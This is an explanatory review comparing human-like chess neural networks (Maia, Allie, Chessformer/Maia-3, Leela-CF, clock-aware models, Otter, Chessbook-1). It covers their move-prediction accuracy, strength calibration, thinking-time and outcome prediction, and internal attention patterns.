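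| c | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia 1900's score against itself without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | – |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% |

For Maia 1900, searching with every value of c from 10 down to 1 improved both the predictions and the results. At c = 2, its accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points and its score implied a lead of about 350 Elo points over the version without search. At c = 0.5 it was even stronger, but its predictions were worse than without search. Jacob and colleagues attribute the poor results of the earlier Maia experiment to its use of a standard engine's settings.

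The stronger the players, the more search helped to predict their moves, and the smaller the best c became. Search hardly helped for players rated 1100, who needed the largest c of the three groups. This fits the idea that stronger players calculate more and respond to smaller differences between moves. Each network also gained more from search when it predicted players rated above its own training band, so a restrained search changes a weaker player's choices in roughly the direction people improve.

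Search also helped more in slower games. For players rated 1900, it added 0.8 points of accuracy in games with three minutes per player, 1.7 with ten minutes, and 2.2 with fifteen minutes and a fifteen-second increment. The last figure is rather uncertain because few games were that slow, but players rated 1500 showed a similar, weaker trend.

Search improved the whole set of move probabilities as well as the top choice. After Jacob and colleagues converted the search results into a smooth policy, Maia 1900's perplexity fell from 4.22 to 4.13 at c = 2. They did not test the program against people, so they could not tell whether it now played at the level of the players it had learned from.

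### A chess game as a sequence

Athul Paul Jacob, the first author of that study, also worked on Allie. Allie is designed like a language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Allie predicts the next move from all the moves before it. Its vocabulary has 1,968 moves, each written as a starting square and a destination, such as e2e4. It never receives the board position, so it has to learn where the pieces are and what the rules allow from the moves alone.

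Allie learned the rules almost perfectly. Its most probable move was legal 100.0% of the time in human games and 99.9% of the time in games of random legal moves, which soon reach positions no person would allow. In the random games, the figure dropped to 96.6% when the king was in check.

Allie's input gives the two players' ratings and the time control before the first move. Maia-2 learns a separate list of numbers for each rating band, but Allie learns only two lists, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, and blends them. For a rating k, the 500 list gets a weight of (3000 − k)/2500 and the 3000 list gets the rest, so a player rated 1500 gets 60% of the first and 40% of the second. Neighbouring ratings therefore have similar inputs, and the network can learn about a rating with few games from games at other ratings.

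Zhang and colleagues took the 2022 blitz games on Lichess and discarded many games between weaker players, so that each 100-point rating band had roughly the same number. This left 91 million games for training. The network has 355 million parameters, about 15 times as many as Maia-2. They started from the parameters of GPT-2, an English language model, and trained the network for two weeks on eight graphics cards.

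More training games would probably help more than a larger network. Halving the training data lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, while more than doubling the number of parameters raised it by 0.3 points. But a year of Lichess blitz is a large part of the games available online, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily collect ten times as many.

### Three outputs, all learned from people

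Allie has separate outputs for the next move, the player's thinking time and the result of the game. Its loss for each position is

−log p(human's move) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)².

Resigning counts as a move, so the first output also learns to predict when people resign. The result is recorded as +1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. Training uses no engine evaluations, so the value, like Maia's, reflects how people's games end.

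For games that somebody won, Zhang and colleagues compared how often Allie and Stockfish picked the winner:

| Stage of the game | Stockfish, ratings within 10 points | Allie, ratings within 10 points | Stockfish, ratings over 100 apart | Allie, ratings over 100 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 50.4% | 55.2% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Middlegame | 62.9% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| Endgame | 73.9% | 74.3% | 82.5% | 83.7% |

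Much of Allie's advantage in the last two columns comes from information about which player is stronger. Allie was also ahead when the ratings were almost equal, probably because it had learned which advantages people fail to convert. In one opening, Black had a knight for two pawns but could no longer castle. Stockfish gave Black a 77% chance of winning, while Allie gave White a 79% chance because Black needed to play a series of exact moves. Black made a mistake and lost within five moves.

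Allie's value is less reliable where the result depends on concrete calculation. In another game it gave Black a 67% chance of winning although White had a winning queen sacrifice, which the human player found. Search can correct this kind of error by trying the sacrifice and examining the positions that follow.

### More search where people think longer

AlphaZero runs the same number of simulations for every move. People think for a long time about some moves and play others at once, so Zhang and colleagues set Allie's number of simulations in proportion to how long it predicts a human would think. Allie averages 50 simulations per move. At ten simulations per predicted second, for example, it would run 10 for a one-second move and 120 for a twelve-second move. The search is limited by the number of simulations, not by time, so a faster computer does not make Allie play better.

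With c fixed, varying the budget would also change λ, which is roughly c/√N. Going from 25 simulations to 100 would halve λ, and Allie would stray furthest from human play in the positions where people think hardest. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by raising c in proportion to the square root of the budget. In this example, c doubles and λ stays the same.

### Predicting moves, thinking time and resignations

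Allie's policy matched 55.7% of human moves on 884,049 positions from games kept out of training, after the usual exclusion of opening moves and moves made with little time left. The Maia network nearest to the players' rating matched 51.6%. Part of that lead comes from the choice of test games, which covered the rating bands about equally and so included many players far outside Maia's training range of 1100 to 1999. Allie is also a much larger network, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

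Adaptive search raised Allie's average accuracy at predicting moves only to 55.9%, but from a rating of about 2300 upwards, Allie predicted moves better with search than with the policy alone. Even at those ratings, the two versions usually choose the same move, but the few moves per game on which they differ can change the result if they include the blunders.

Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with the real ones, so they account for about half of the variation. Allie tends to predict too little time for the moves people think about longest. Training it to minimize squared error encourages this, because that error is smallest when the prediction equals the average. If four out of five players take 2 seconds and the fifth takes 20, the best prediction is 5.6 seconds, which is too long for four of them and far too short for the fifth.

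Allie's input also includes the time control but not how much time is left on the clock. Dziwniel and Lu later found that players in severe time trouble moved after 1.2 seconds on average. Their model predicted 1.3 seconds with information about time and 3.1 seconds without it.

Zhang and colleagues had Allie resign only when it assigned resigning a higher probability than any legal move and its value estimate for the position was below −0.9, which means an expected score under 0.05. By this rule, Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human had played on. At that 0.1% error rate, Allie would resign early in at most about one 40-move game in 25, most likely in a position that was already lost.

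### The games on Lichess

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Allie could match its opponents' strength by having it play blitz on Lichess for several weeks, where they collected 7,483 games with 2,412 people. According to Lichess' call for players, *Play against @AllieTheChessBot, yet another human-like chess bot*, the account accepted only casual games, which do not affect ratings, and its configuration changed after every game.

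The study compared four versions of Allie and the set of Maia networks. The two versions with search used the same average number of simulations. All except the greedy version adapted to the opponent's rating. The table gives the calibration error, in Elo points, over opponents grouped into 200-point bands, and the performance at both ends of the scale:

| Program | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100 | Performance against 2500 |
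|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, policy alone | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

With adaptive search, Allie was nearly as strong as its opponents at every level. At the top level, it performed 392 points better than its policy alone, although the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points in overall move-matching accuracy. So a program's accuracy at predicting moves is a poor guide to how well it plays.

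How Allie distributed its simulations also seems to have mattered. Against players rated 2500, adaptive search performed 210 points better than fixed search. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that thinking longer at critical moments, as people do, is important for expert play.

Some of the smaller differences may be luck. If the games had been spread evenly over the five programs and eight rating bands, each combination would have had about 190 games, and chance would typically move a performance rating by about 25 points. Even a perfectly calibrated program would then show a mean error of about 20. This makes the drop from 80 to 49 less convincing, but a difference of 210 points is too large to attribute to chance unless the top band had very few games. People may also have played less carefully in casual games against a bot, which would make all five programs look stronger than they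 are.

Search made calibration slightly worse against the weakest players. Against players rated 1100, Allie was 34 points too strong with its policy alone and 96 points too strong with adaptive search. This may be because Allie used the same λ at every level, whereas Maia needed a larger c to imitate players rated 1100 than to imitate stronger ones. Raising λ for weaker opponents might correct this.

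### What the players noticed

After each game, Allie's developers sent the opponent a short survey. Of those who answered, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie had played like a human, compared with 24.8% for Maia. The difference was larger for enjoyment, at 38.6% against 27.5%. A player rated 1139 compared Allie favourably with Lichess's weakened Stockfish, which would give up its queen for no reason. The player wrote that a novice might miss a fork but would at least try to save the queen.

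Players also repeatedly complained that Allie blundered late in games and that it sometimes thought for a long time when only one move made sense. One opponent, rated 1998, noticed that Allie took several seconds to capture a rook at the end of its own combination. A person would have planned the capture in advance and played it immediately, but Allie predicts a new thinking time at every move and stores no plan from earlier moves.

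Other comments concerned its judgement. A player rated 2004 thought it traded pieces too readily when it was a piece down, where a human would keep pieces on the board and hope for a mistake. A player rated 2038, who had faced the version without search, wrote that a lost piece "seemed to come out of nowhere". One person said that Allie resigned exactly when a human would, while two others had expected it to resign, but it didn't.

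The complaint about late blunders could be right even though Allie's accuracy in the offline results rose as games went on. Endgames contain many forced or obvious moves, which raise the match rate, and a single terrible move can lose the game while hardly lowering that rate.

Another reason for caution, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that everyone knew they were playing a bot. People who expect a program to make strange moves may notice oddities that they would overlook in a human opponent. The 2004-rated player said that he or she would probably not have suspected anything in a normal game. Zhang and colleagues propose a proper Turing test, in which players would not know whether their opponent was Allie or a person of similar rating. They also want to test the method in slower games. The project's code page, ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, now points to a second version that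 supports every time control.

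## Chessformer: one network design trained for both goals

Allie and AlphaZero differ in both network design and training data, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more. Monroe and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison with Chessformer, a network design they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained it on games between people to produce Maia-3, which predicts human moves, and on an engine's self-play games to produce Leela-CF, which plays to win.

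The design began with the engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), whose volunteers had spent two years adapting transformers, the type of network behind language models, to chess. Daniel Monroe described the results in Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), and Maia Chess now lists him among its model developers.

### From squares to moves

In Leela's older networks, as in the original Maia, each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. Information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1, even though a bishop can get there in one move. Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the unit that a transformer processes, so any two squares can exchange information within a single layer.

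The input for each square has 12 numbers, one for each type of piece in each colour. The number for the piece on the square is 1 and the rest are 0. The network also receives 12 such numbers for each of the seven previous positions, which makes 96 per square.

Each layer then uses attention to mix information between squares. As in Maia-2, several units called heads work in parallel, each multiplying queries by keys to score how relevant one token is to another. These scores depend mostly on what is on the squares. Chessformer adds a second score, the Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), which depends on how the squares are connected on the board.

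One of Monroe and colleagues' examples has a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5. Suppose a head compares c5 with g8, where the black king stands, and c3, which is empty. The ordinary scores might be 2 for the knight, 2 for the king and 0 for the empty square, giving the knight and the king 47% of the attention each. If GAB adds 2 to every square a rook's move from c1, the totals become 4, 2 and 2. The knight now gets 79%, and the other two squares share the rest equally.

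The network recalculates the bias for each position. In the largest version of Maia-3, it condenses the board into 128 numbers and uses them to produce 128 weights for each head. Each weight belongs to a template, a table learned in training with one number for every pair of squares. The head's bias is the weighted sum of these templates. A head can therefore strengthen long diagonals in an open position and weaken them when pawns block the board.

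Earlier transformers represented distance on the board less well. The searchless DeepMind model read the squares as a single line of text, which put two opposite corners furthest apart even though they share a diagonal. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes a forerunner of Chessformer, also argues that how a transformer represents position largely determines how well it plays chess.

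To choose a move, the network scores all 64 × 64, or 4,096, pairs of starting and destination squares, with extra scores for the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. It calculates a starting list and a destination list of numbers for each square. The score for 5.Bxb5 in the Lichess sample game comes from multiplying c4's starting list by b5's destination list. Castling counts as a king move of two squares. Allie has a separate vocabulary entry for each move, whereas in Chessformer all moves from c4 share the same starting list. A second output predicts a win, a draw or a loss.

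### Two sets of games

The main differences between the two networks are:

| | Maia-3 (largest version) | Leela-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | Lichess blitz, January 2023 to July 2025 | Leela's self-play games from a run in April 2024 |
| Policy learns to predict | The move the person played | How the search divided its simulations among the moves |
| Additional input | Both players' ratings | Castling rights, repetitions and moves since the last capture or pawn move |
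| Layers | 8 | 15 |
| Parameters | 79 million | 191 million |

For Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues divided the games into 22 rating bins and drew about equally from each, so that weaker players' games would not dominate the training. They dropped moves made after either player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds. Like Allie, the network represents a rating by blending two learned lists of numbers, but its lists stand for ratings of 0 and 5000.

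Leela-CF learned from games already played by another Leela network, which had 100 million parameters and used about 600 simulations per move. This avoided generating new games, the part of AlphaZero's method that takes the most computation. Leela-CF ended up stronger than the network that played those games. In early experiments, it made almost no difference whether the games came from an older type of network or from a Chessformer, so the strength of the search seems to matter more than the design of the network.

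### Maia-3's predictions

Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3 on the positions that Zhang and colleagues had used for Allie:

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie, adaptive search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie, policy alone | 355 million | 55.7% |
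| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |

The training games might explain some of these differences, though the choice of positions cannot. Maia-3 trained on 31 months of blitz games and Allie on 12, and Allie scored a percentage point lower when its developers halved its data. Maia-2 is at a disadvantage on a blitz test because it trained on rapid games and does not receive earlier positions.

Earlier positions helped the small Maia-3, which scored 54.0% with the current position alone and 55.4% with the last seven as well. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain. The improvement shrank steadily as players' ratings rose. Monroe and colleagues think the earlier moves reveal something about the player, which makes inconsistent players a little easier to predict.

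Enlarging the network had the opposite pattern, improving accuracy several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Weak players' moves vary so much that accuracy seems to level off at around 50%, however good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves takes more chess skill. For very strong players, the largest Maia-3 was up to five percentage points more accurate than the best earlier model without search.

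Monroe and colleagues also say that Maia-3 outperforms models with search, and it does on the overall average. But they left Allie's search version out of their breakdown by rating because it took too much computing power to run. Search had improved Allie's predictions only for players rated above about 2300, so Maia-3's lead over that version could be smaller than five points among the highest-rated players. They also tested Maia-3 only on recorded positions, and Allie's results had shown that accuracy on such positions is a weak indicator of strength in a game.

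### Leela-CF without search

To measure strength, Monroe and colleagues repeated the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues designed, with 200 games between each pair of programs. They fixed the DeepMind model at its earlier rating of 2299. Leela-CNN, one of Leela's older networks, is about the same size as Leela-CF and uses the design that passes information between neighbouring squares.

| Program | How it picks a move | Rating | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
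|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | Policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF | Value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| DeepMind's searchless model | Value | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela-CNN | Policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela-CNN | Value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |

Playing by value means running the network on the position after each legal move, so it takes about 20 times as much computation as playing by policy. With its policy alone, Leela-CF should score about 61% against the DeepMind model while using less than a fiftieth of the computation.

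The two models in this comparison differ in training as well as design, since the DeepMind model learned from Stockfish's evaluations and Leela-CF from Leela's searches. Lc0's series of networks shows the effect of design more clearly. In August 2022, the project's first transformer, BT1, played only 13 points better without search than its best older network, T78, with about half the parameters. The next, BT2, had more heads and an early form of GAB, and was 123 points ahead of T78 with fewer parameters than BT1. By February 2024, BT4, which was about twice the size of its predecessors, was 270 points ahead. Lc0 estimates that the board-dependent bias alone made a network play as if it were 50% larger, while running 10% slower.

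### Leela-CF with search, and the matches against Stockfish

Leela-CF also outperformed Leela-CNN when Monroe and colleagues put the networks back into the full engine. It won three matches of 2,000 games each by 105 to 112 Elo points. In the first, it won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. Each player had roughly 8, 16 or 32 seconds per game, plus a small increment. The lead was less than half as large as it had been without search, probably because search corrects many of the older network's mistakes.

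Leela also won tournaments against Stockfish with Chessformer networks weaker than Leela-CF. In January 2023 it won TCEC Cup 11, a knockout event with 32 engines. The forum post *Lc0 wins TCEC Cup 11 Final* (sarona, 2023) links to the version that played, which had a BT2 network. According to Chessdom's *TCEC Season 24 kicks off with Lc0 winning the Cup*, Stockfish took the lead in games 3 and 4 of the final, Leela levelled the match by trapping a bishop in game 7, and Leela then took the match with a win in the pair of games 15 and 16.

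The other two titles came in TCEC Swiss 6 and 7. In a Swiss tournament, no engine is eliminated, and each round pairs engines with similar scores. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that Leela scored 15½ points out of 22 and Stockfish 14½. The two tied their two-game match, so Leela finished ahead by doing better against the other engines.

Longer matches have favoured Stockfish. The TCEC season ends with a Superfinal of 100 games between the two best engines. In the season of Leela's cup win, another BT2 network lost the Superfinal 48–52, with 16 wins, 20 losses and 64 draws, according to Lc0. That is too close to establish which engine was better. Stockfish won Season 28 more clearly, by 57½–42½, for its eleventh title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. Chessdom also reports that Leela came third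 in the league in Season 29 and missed the Superfinal. The new design brought Leela close enough to beat Stockfish in short events but did not make it the stronger engine.

### What the design decides and what the target decides

The clearest evidence about the design comes from much smaller networks. Monroe and colleagues trained versions with about 4 or 5 million parameters that differed in how they represented the board's geometry. They did this once with human games and once with engine games:

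| Board geometry | Accuracy on human moves | Accuracy on engine moves | Rating among the engine versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned label for each square | 54.7% | 56.6% | 0 |
| A fixed bias for each distance and direction | 54.6% | 57.5% | 40 |
| GAB | 55.4% | 58.5% | 83 |
| GAB, about a third fewer parameters | 54.8% | 57.0% | −4 |

GAB improved both kinds of network, and a GAB network with a third fewer parameters roughly matched the simplest method on both tasks. The fixed bias helped only the engine versions, so a change that makes a network better at chess doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting people's moves.

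These small networks also come closer to a controlled comparison than Maia-3 and Leela-CF, which differ in size, depth, inputs and length of training. The small GAB networks for the two tasks both have eight layers and 256 numbers per square. One learned to predict human moves and the other to choose an engine's moves. They differ mainly in the games and moves they learned from.

Size is unlikely to explain the large pair either. Increasing Maia-3 from 5 to 79 million parameters brought its predictions closer to human play, so extra capacity improves whatever a network is trained to do. The 2020 experiments also support this, since Maia used the same older design as Leela but predicted human moves much better than any Leela network.

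Monroe and colleagues do not report how often Leela-CF chooses the human's move or how Maia-3 performs in Leela-CF's tournament. Those results would directly test whether the training target determined which kind of player resulted. The conclusion that it did is still well supported, but only by indirect comparisons.

Monroe and colleagues conclude more broadly that human compatibility and task performance "need not be opposing goals". This is true of the network's design, since modelling the board's geometry better helped with both. But the goals do conflict in positions where people often go wrong, because one policy with the same inputs cannot both reproduce their mistakes and avoid them.

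The two goals overlap more as players improve, because strong players choose the best move more often. A network that predicts a grandmaster's combination has to recognize it in some way. This may be why a larger network helped much more with strong players, and why Maia-3's biggest gains came among the strongest players.

In principle, one network could serve both purposes if an input specified which was wanted. Maia-3's rating input goes up to 5000, which Monroe and colleagues describe as engine level, but the network was trained only on games between people, the strongest of whom they put at about 3000. Setting the input to 5000 would therefore require the network to extrapolate far beyond its training data. Adding engine games with a rating of 5000 might solve this problem, but Monroe and colleagues trained two separate networks instead.

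### Inside the networks

Using one token per square makes it easier to trace a calculation to a place on the board, which is how Jenner and colleagues had found signs of look-ahead in an earlier Leela network. Monroe and colleagues measured how the two parts of attention vary in Maia-3. For a given square, the GAB part stays similar from one position to the next (average correlation 0.77), but it is almost uncorrelated between different squares. The ordinary part changes a lot between positions (0.23) but is similar across the squares within a position (0.82). GAB therefore seems to carry mostly geometry, and the ordinary part mostly information about which pieces matter.

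They also trained a second network to break down part of Maia-3's internal calculations into 8,192 features and looked at the first 20 from each of two layers. Many had a clear meaning, such as a square from which a knight can give check or a king in danger of mate on the back rank. They could not interpret several others and call all of this work preliminary.

Such patterns can also be wrong. One head in Lc0's BT4 network usually picks out the enemy pieces that can reach a square, but in one position it connects a knight on d4 with f6, which the knight can't reach. The head apparently relies on a shortcut that combines the type of piece with any familiar kind of move.

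The rating input changes Maia-3's level of play without changing its parameters, so the same network can be studied at different skill levels. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in the 23-million-parameter version. At each level, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed. The average of the heads' layer numbers, weighted by each head's effect, shows roughly where in the network the move's score comes from.

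For forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved between 0.52 and 0.88 layers deeper, depending on the piece, with knight forks moving furthest. It rose with every 100 rating points. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads became four to eight times as influential and accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. At higher ratings, the network thus appears to add later calculations to the earlier ones it uses at every rating.

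Growing confidence in good moves cannot fully explain the shift, because blunders also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper while their probability fell. Litman compares the result with evidence that human experts plan further ahead. But in chess puzzles, solutions to mates in three shifted no further than solutions to mates in one, so a shift to deeper layers does not necessarily mean more moves of look-ahead. Early results for the 5- and 79-million-parameter versions suggest the same general pattern.

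## Tests on new games: prediction, strength and time pressure

Neither Maia-3 nor Allie receives the time left on the players' clocks. In November 2026 Dziwniel and Lu measured how much worse a human-like model performs without this information, using games played after its training data ended.

### Two models, one with a clock

Two networks, each with about 23 million parameters, use Maia-3's design. Both trained for a million steps on the same Lichess games, split about equally between bullet, blitz and rapid. The clock-aware network has four tokens in addition to the 64 for the squares: one for the time control, two for the players' remaining time, and one that summarizes how long the previous eight half-moves took. The clock-blind network receives zeros in place of this information.

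The test set contained about 1.5 million positions from May 2026, with players rated 1200 to 2500. The table groups them by how much of the starting time the player had left:

| Time left | Clock-aware | Clock-blind | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 1.15 |
| Under 5% | 59.05% | 56.61% | 2.45 |
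| All positions | 56.19% | 55.46% | 0.73 |

Both networks do worst when the player has plenty of time, probably because that group contains most of the openings, where many moves are reasonable. The rows therefore differ in the kind of position as well as in how much time the player has, and only the last column gives a fair comparison.

Positions with under 5% of the time left contribute only about a tenth of the overall gain in the last row of that column, because they make up about 3% of the test set. Most of the gain comes from small improvements in ordinary positions. Some of these improvements may have nothing to do with time pressure, since the clock-blind network also lacks the time control and cannot tell a bullet game from a rapid one.

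The clock helped more with stronger players. In severe time trouble, it added 1.9 points for players rated 1200–1500 and 2.7 for those rated 2100–2500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that strong players manage their time more systematically, which makes the clock's effects easier to learn.

These gains are probably not due to luck in training. Dziwniel and Lu trained three more pairs of networks from different random starting points, for a quarter as long, and every clock-aware network beat every clock-blind one. The average gain was 0.61 points overall and 2.36 in severe time trouble.

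### Changing the clock and nothing else

Dziwniel and Lu also sampled moves from both networks and compared their average centipawn loss with that of human players, who lost an average of 60 centipawns per move with ample time and 136 in severe time trouble. The clock-blind network played too weakly with ample time and too strongly in severe time trouble, where its moves lost 14.9 centipawns less than the human ones. It has to use one set of probabilities for both situations, so its play falls somewhere between the two. The clock-aware network was within 1.4 centipawns of the human average in severe time trouble, a difference small enough to be chance.

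They then took positions in which the player really had been short of time and ran the clock-aware network on each of them twice. It received the real clock information in one run and, in the other, inputs typical of a player with plenty of time. These are the results for positions with under 5% of the time left:

| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware network, real clock | 11.4% |
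| Clock-blind network | 9.5% |
| Clock-aware network, clock changed to ample time | 9.0% |

The second run controls for the difficulty of the positions. Players often run short of time late in the game or after a difficult middlegame, and a network might blunder more in such positions simply because they are hard. Both runs used the same boards, ratings and network parameters, so the fall from 11.4% to 9.0% can only come from the inputs that changed. Those inputs include the clock and the pace of the last eight half-moves, and the test does not separate their effects.

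In a separate sample, the blunder rate rose gradually from 5.2% to 8.8% as Dziwniel and Lu reduced the time left on the clock from 100% to 2%.

Most of the blunders in the table do not depend on the clock. The network still blundered about four-fifths as often as before when its inputs indicated ample time, so the positions themselves seem to be difficult. This fits Anderson and colleagues' earlier finding that a position's difficulty predicts errors better than the time left does.

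The experiment identifies a cause inside the network, which is a weaker result than identifying one in people. If players who run short of time are also often having a bad day, the network will learn to associate having little time left with blunders, whether or not haste causes them. Unlike the accuracy gains, the blunder figures come from only one network of each kind.

### Thinking time and the move

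The clock-aware network also predicts, for each legal move, how long a person would think before playing it. In the same position, it can predict a short time for a forced recapture and a long time for a risky sacrifice. Allie makes only one time prediction per position, which may be why its opponents complained that it took a long time to move when it had only one sensible option.

Each prediction gives a probability for each of 121 one-second steps, whereas Allie predicts only an average time. The typical error was 2.33 seconds for the clock-aware network and 3.45 seconds for the clock-blind one. The clock-aware network's error rose to 3.75 seconds without the part of the calculation that depends on the move.

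Clock information also improved predictions of the game's outcome (win, draw or loss). The clock-aware network was right in 64.9% of positions, compared with 60.8% for the network without clock information. A player who is a pawn ahead but has two seconds left is often losing, which can't be seen from the board alone.

### Maia-3 on its own terms and on all games

For a comparison with Maia-3, Dziwniel and Lu trained a larger clock-aware network of 79 million parameters, the same size as the largest Maia-3. They ran the published Maia-3 with its developers' own code, after checking that they could reproduce its reported accuracy of 57.1% on the original test data. The first row below follows Maia-3's own test rules, with the usual filters for openings and low clocks. The other rows relax them:

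| Positions | Number | Maia-3 | Clock-aware network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, Maia-3's rules | 515,927 | 57.46% | 57.88% | 0.42 |
| All blitz | 721,907 | 57.04% | 57.60% | 0.56 |
| All time controls | 1,485,359 | 55.45% | 56.79% | 1.34 |

In a test run by outsiders, Maia-3 matched its published accuracy on games played ten months after its training data ended. Under its own test conditions, it is less than half a point behind the other network. The two networks differ in training games and length of training as well as in their use of the clock, so the clock may not explain even that small gap.

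The gap is much wider in severe time trouble, at 4.92 points. To find out how much of it came from the clock, Dziwniel and Lu gave their network the clock information from a different, randomly chosen position with the same time control. This removed 4.3 of the 4.92 points. That figure probably overstates the clock's contribution, because a network that has learned to rely on the clock may do worse with a false reading than a network trained without one. In the matched pair, the clock added only 2.45 points. Maia-3 was also not trained on bullet games or time scrambles.

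Anyone can repeat these comparisons, because Dziwniel and Lu have published five sets of trained parameters and the test positions. Each position comes from a different game.

### Otter's larger gains

In August 2026 *Otter* reported gains several times larger. Its model has 15.3 million parameters and learned from 117 million rapid games, using a single graphics card for about 30 days. The test used 1.1 million positions from February 2025, with equal numbers from eleven rating bands:

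| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Position and ratings | 47.61% |
| Plus the last 20 moves | 52.85% |
| Plus the time control and clock | 55.23% |

*Otter* concludes that the main limitation of earlier models was treating each position in isolation. However, Maia-2 also receives only the position and the ratings, and its reported accuracy is 53.25%, more than five points above Otter's baseline. Almost any addition may greatly improve a baseline that weak. Adding earlier positions to the small version of Maia-3 raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points from 54.0%.

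The results for the opening moves also suggest that the baseline was weak. In the first ten half-moves, adding history and time together raised Otter's accuracy from 39.46% to 52.09%, the largest gain at any stage of the game. *Otter* attributes this to the player's style and choice of openings. More likely, the version without history made poor use of the position, because after only a few moves the position usually shows what both sides have played, and a list of those moves adds little information.

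The gain of 2.38 points from time is odd for similar reasons. All of Otter's games were rapid, in which players run short of time less often than in bullet, yet the gain is three times what Dziwniel and Lu found across all time controls. The gain is also nearly the same in every rating band, between 2.06 and 2.54 points. *Otter* does not break it down by time left, so we can't tell from these results whether it grows as players run short of time, as it should if it reflects time pressure.

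Otter's lead over Maia-2 is just under two percentage points, but the two models were tested on different positions, because the Maia-2 figure comes from its developers' own paper. Maia-2 has scored 52.0% and about 50% on other test sets, so the choice of positions alone can change its accuracy by more than Otter's lead. Otter was not tested against Maia-3. Otter's 55.23% and Maia-3's 57.46% are not directly comparable because they come from different games, time controls and filters.

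### Three bots on September 2026 games

In October 2026 Marcus compared Maia-3 with two newer models, Allie 2.0 and his own Chessbook-1. All the test games were played in September 2026, after each model's training data ended. Chessbook-1 has 199 million parameters and Allie 2.0 has 5.6 billion, about 70 times as many as Maia-3. Both newer models take the clock as an input.

Allie 2.0, Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 were practically level on 28,000 blitz positions without time scrambles, 4,000 from each of seven rating bands. Allie 2.0 predicted 57.5% of moves, and the other two predicted 57.3% each. Marcus also reports the average probability that each model gave to the human's move, which was 27.9% for Allie 2.0, 27.6% for Maia-3 and 27.3% for Chessbook-1. These averages are geometric means, equal to 1 divided by the perplexity.

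Larger differences appeared on 30,000 positions drawn at random from all rated games, a third of them bullet:

| Players' rating | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 | Chessbook-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–1000 | 45.7% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| 1000–1400 | 51.3% | 52.1% | 51.6% |
| 1400–1800 | 54.6% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| 1800–2200 | 56.7% | 58.1% | 57.6% |
| 2200–2400 | 56.4% | 60.1% | 57.3% |
| Above 2400 | 58.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |

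The last row has only 657 positions, so a gap of three points there is about 20 moves. Otherwise the results agree with Dziwniel and Lu's. Maia-3 is about as good as any model on the kind of game it was trained on, but falls behind when the test includes bullet and time scrambles. Allie 2.0's huge size gave it almost no advantage on blitz.

Marcus sums up his tests with grades from 0 to 100:

| Ability | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
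|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves | 96 | 85 | 99 |
| Playing at the right strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Playing in time scrambles | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Predicting thinking time | 98 | None | 73 |
| Predicting the winner | 97 | 80 | 99 |

According to him, Maia-3 plays too strongly when set to low ratings, and Allie 2.0's strength drifts at both ends of the scale. Of the three, he considers only Chessbook-1 correctly calibrated at every rating.

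He has a commercial interest in Chessbook-1, so someone else should confirm these grades. Dziwniel and Lu's results support his accuracy figures for Maia-3, but they did not test the other two models, and there seems to be no independent test of the strength grades. The grades are also on his own scale and cannot be converted into Elo points, unlike the calibration errors from the original Allie's games on Lichess. In his favour, he grades Allie 2.0 above his own model on three of the five abilities.

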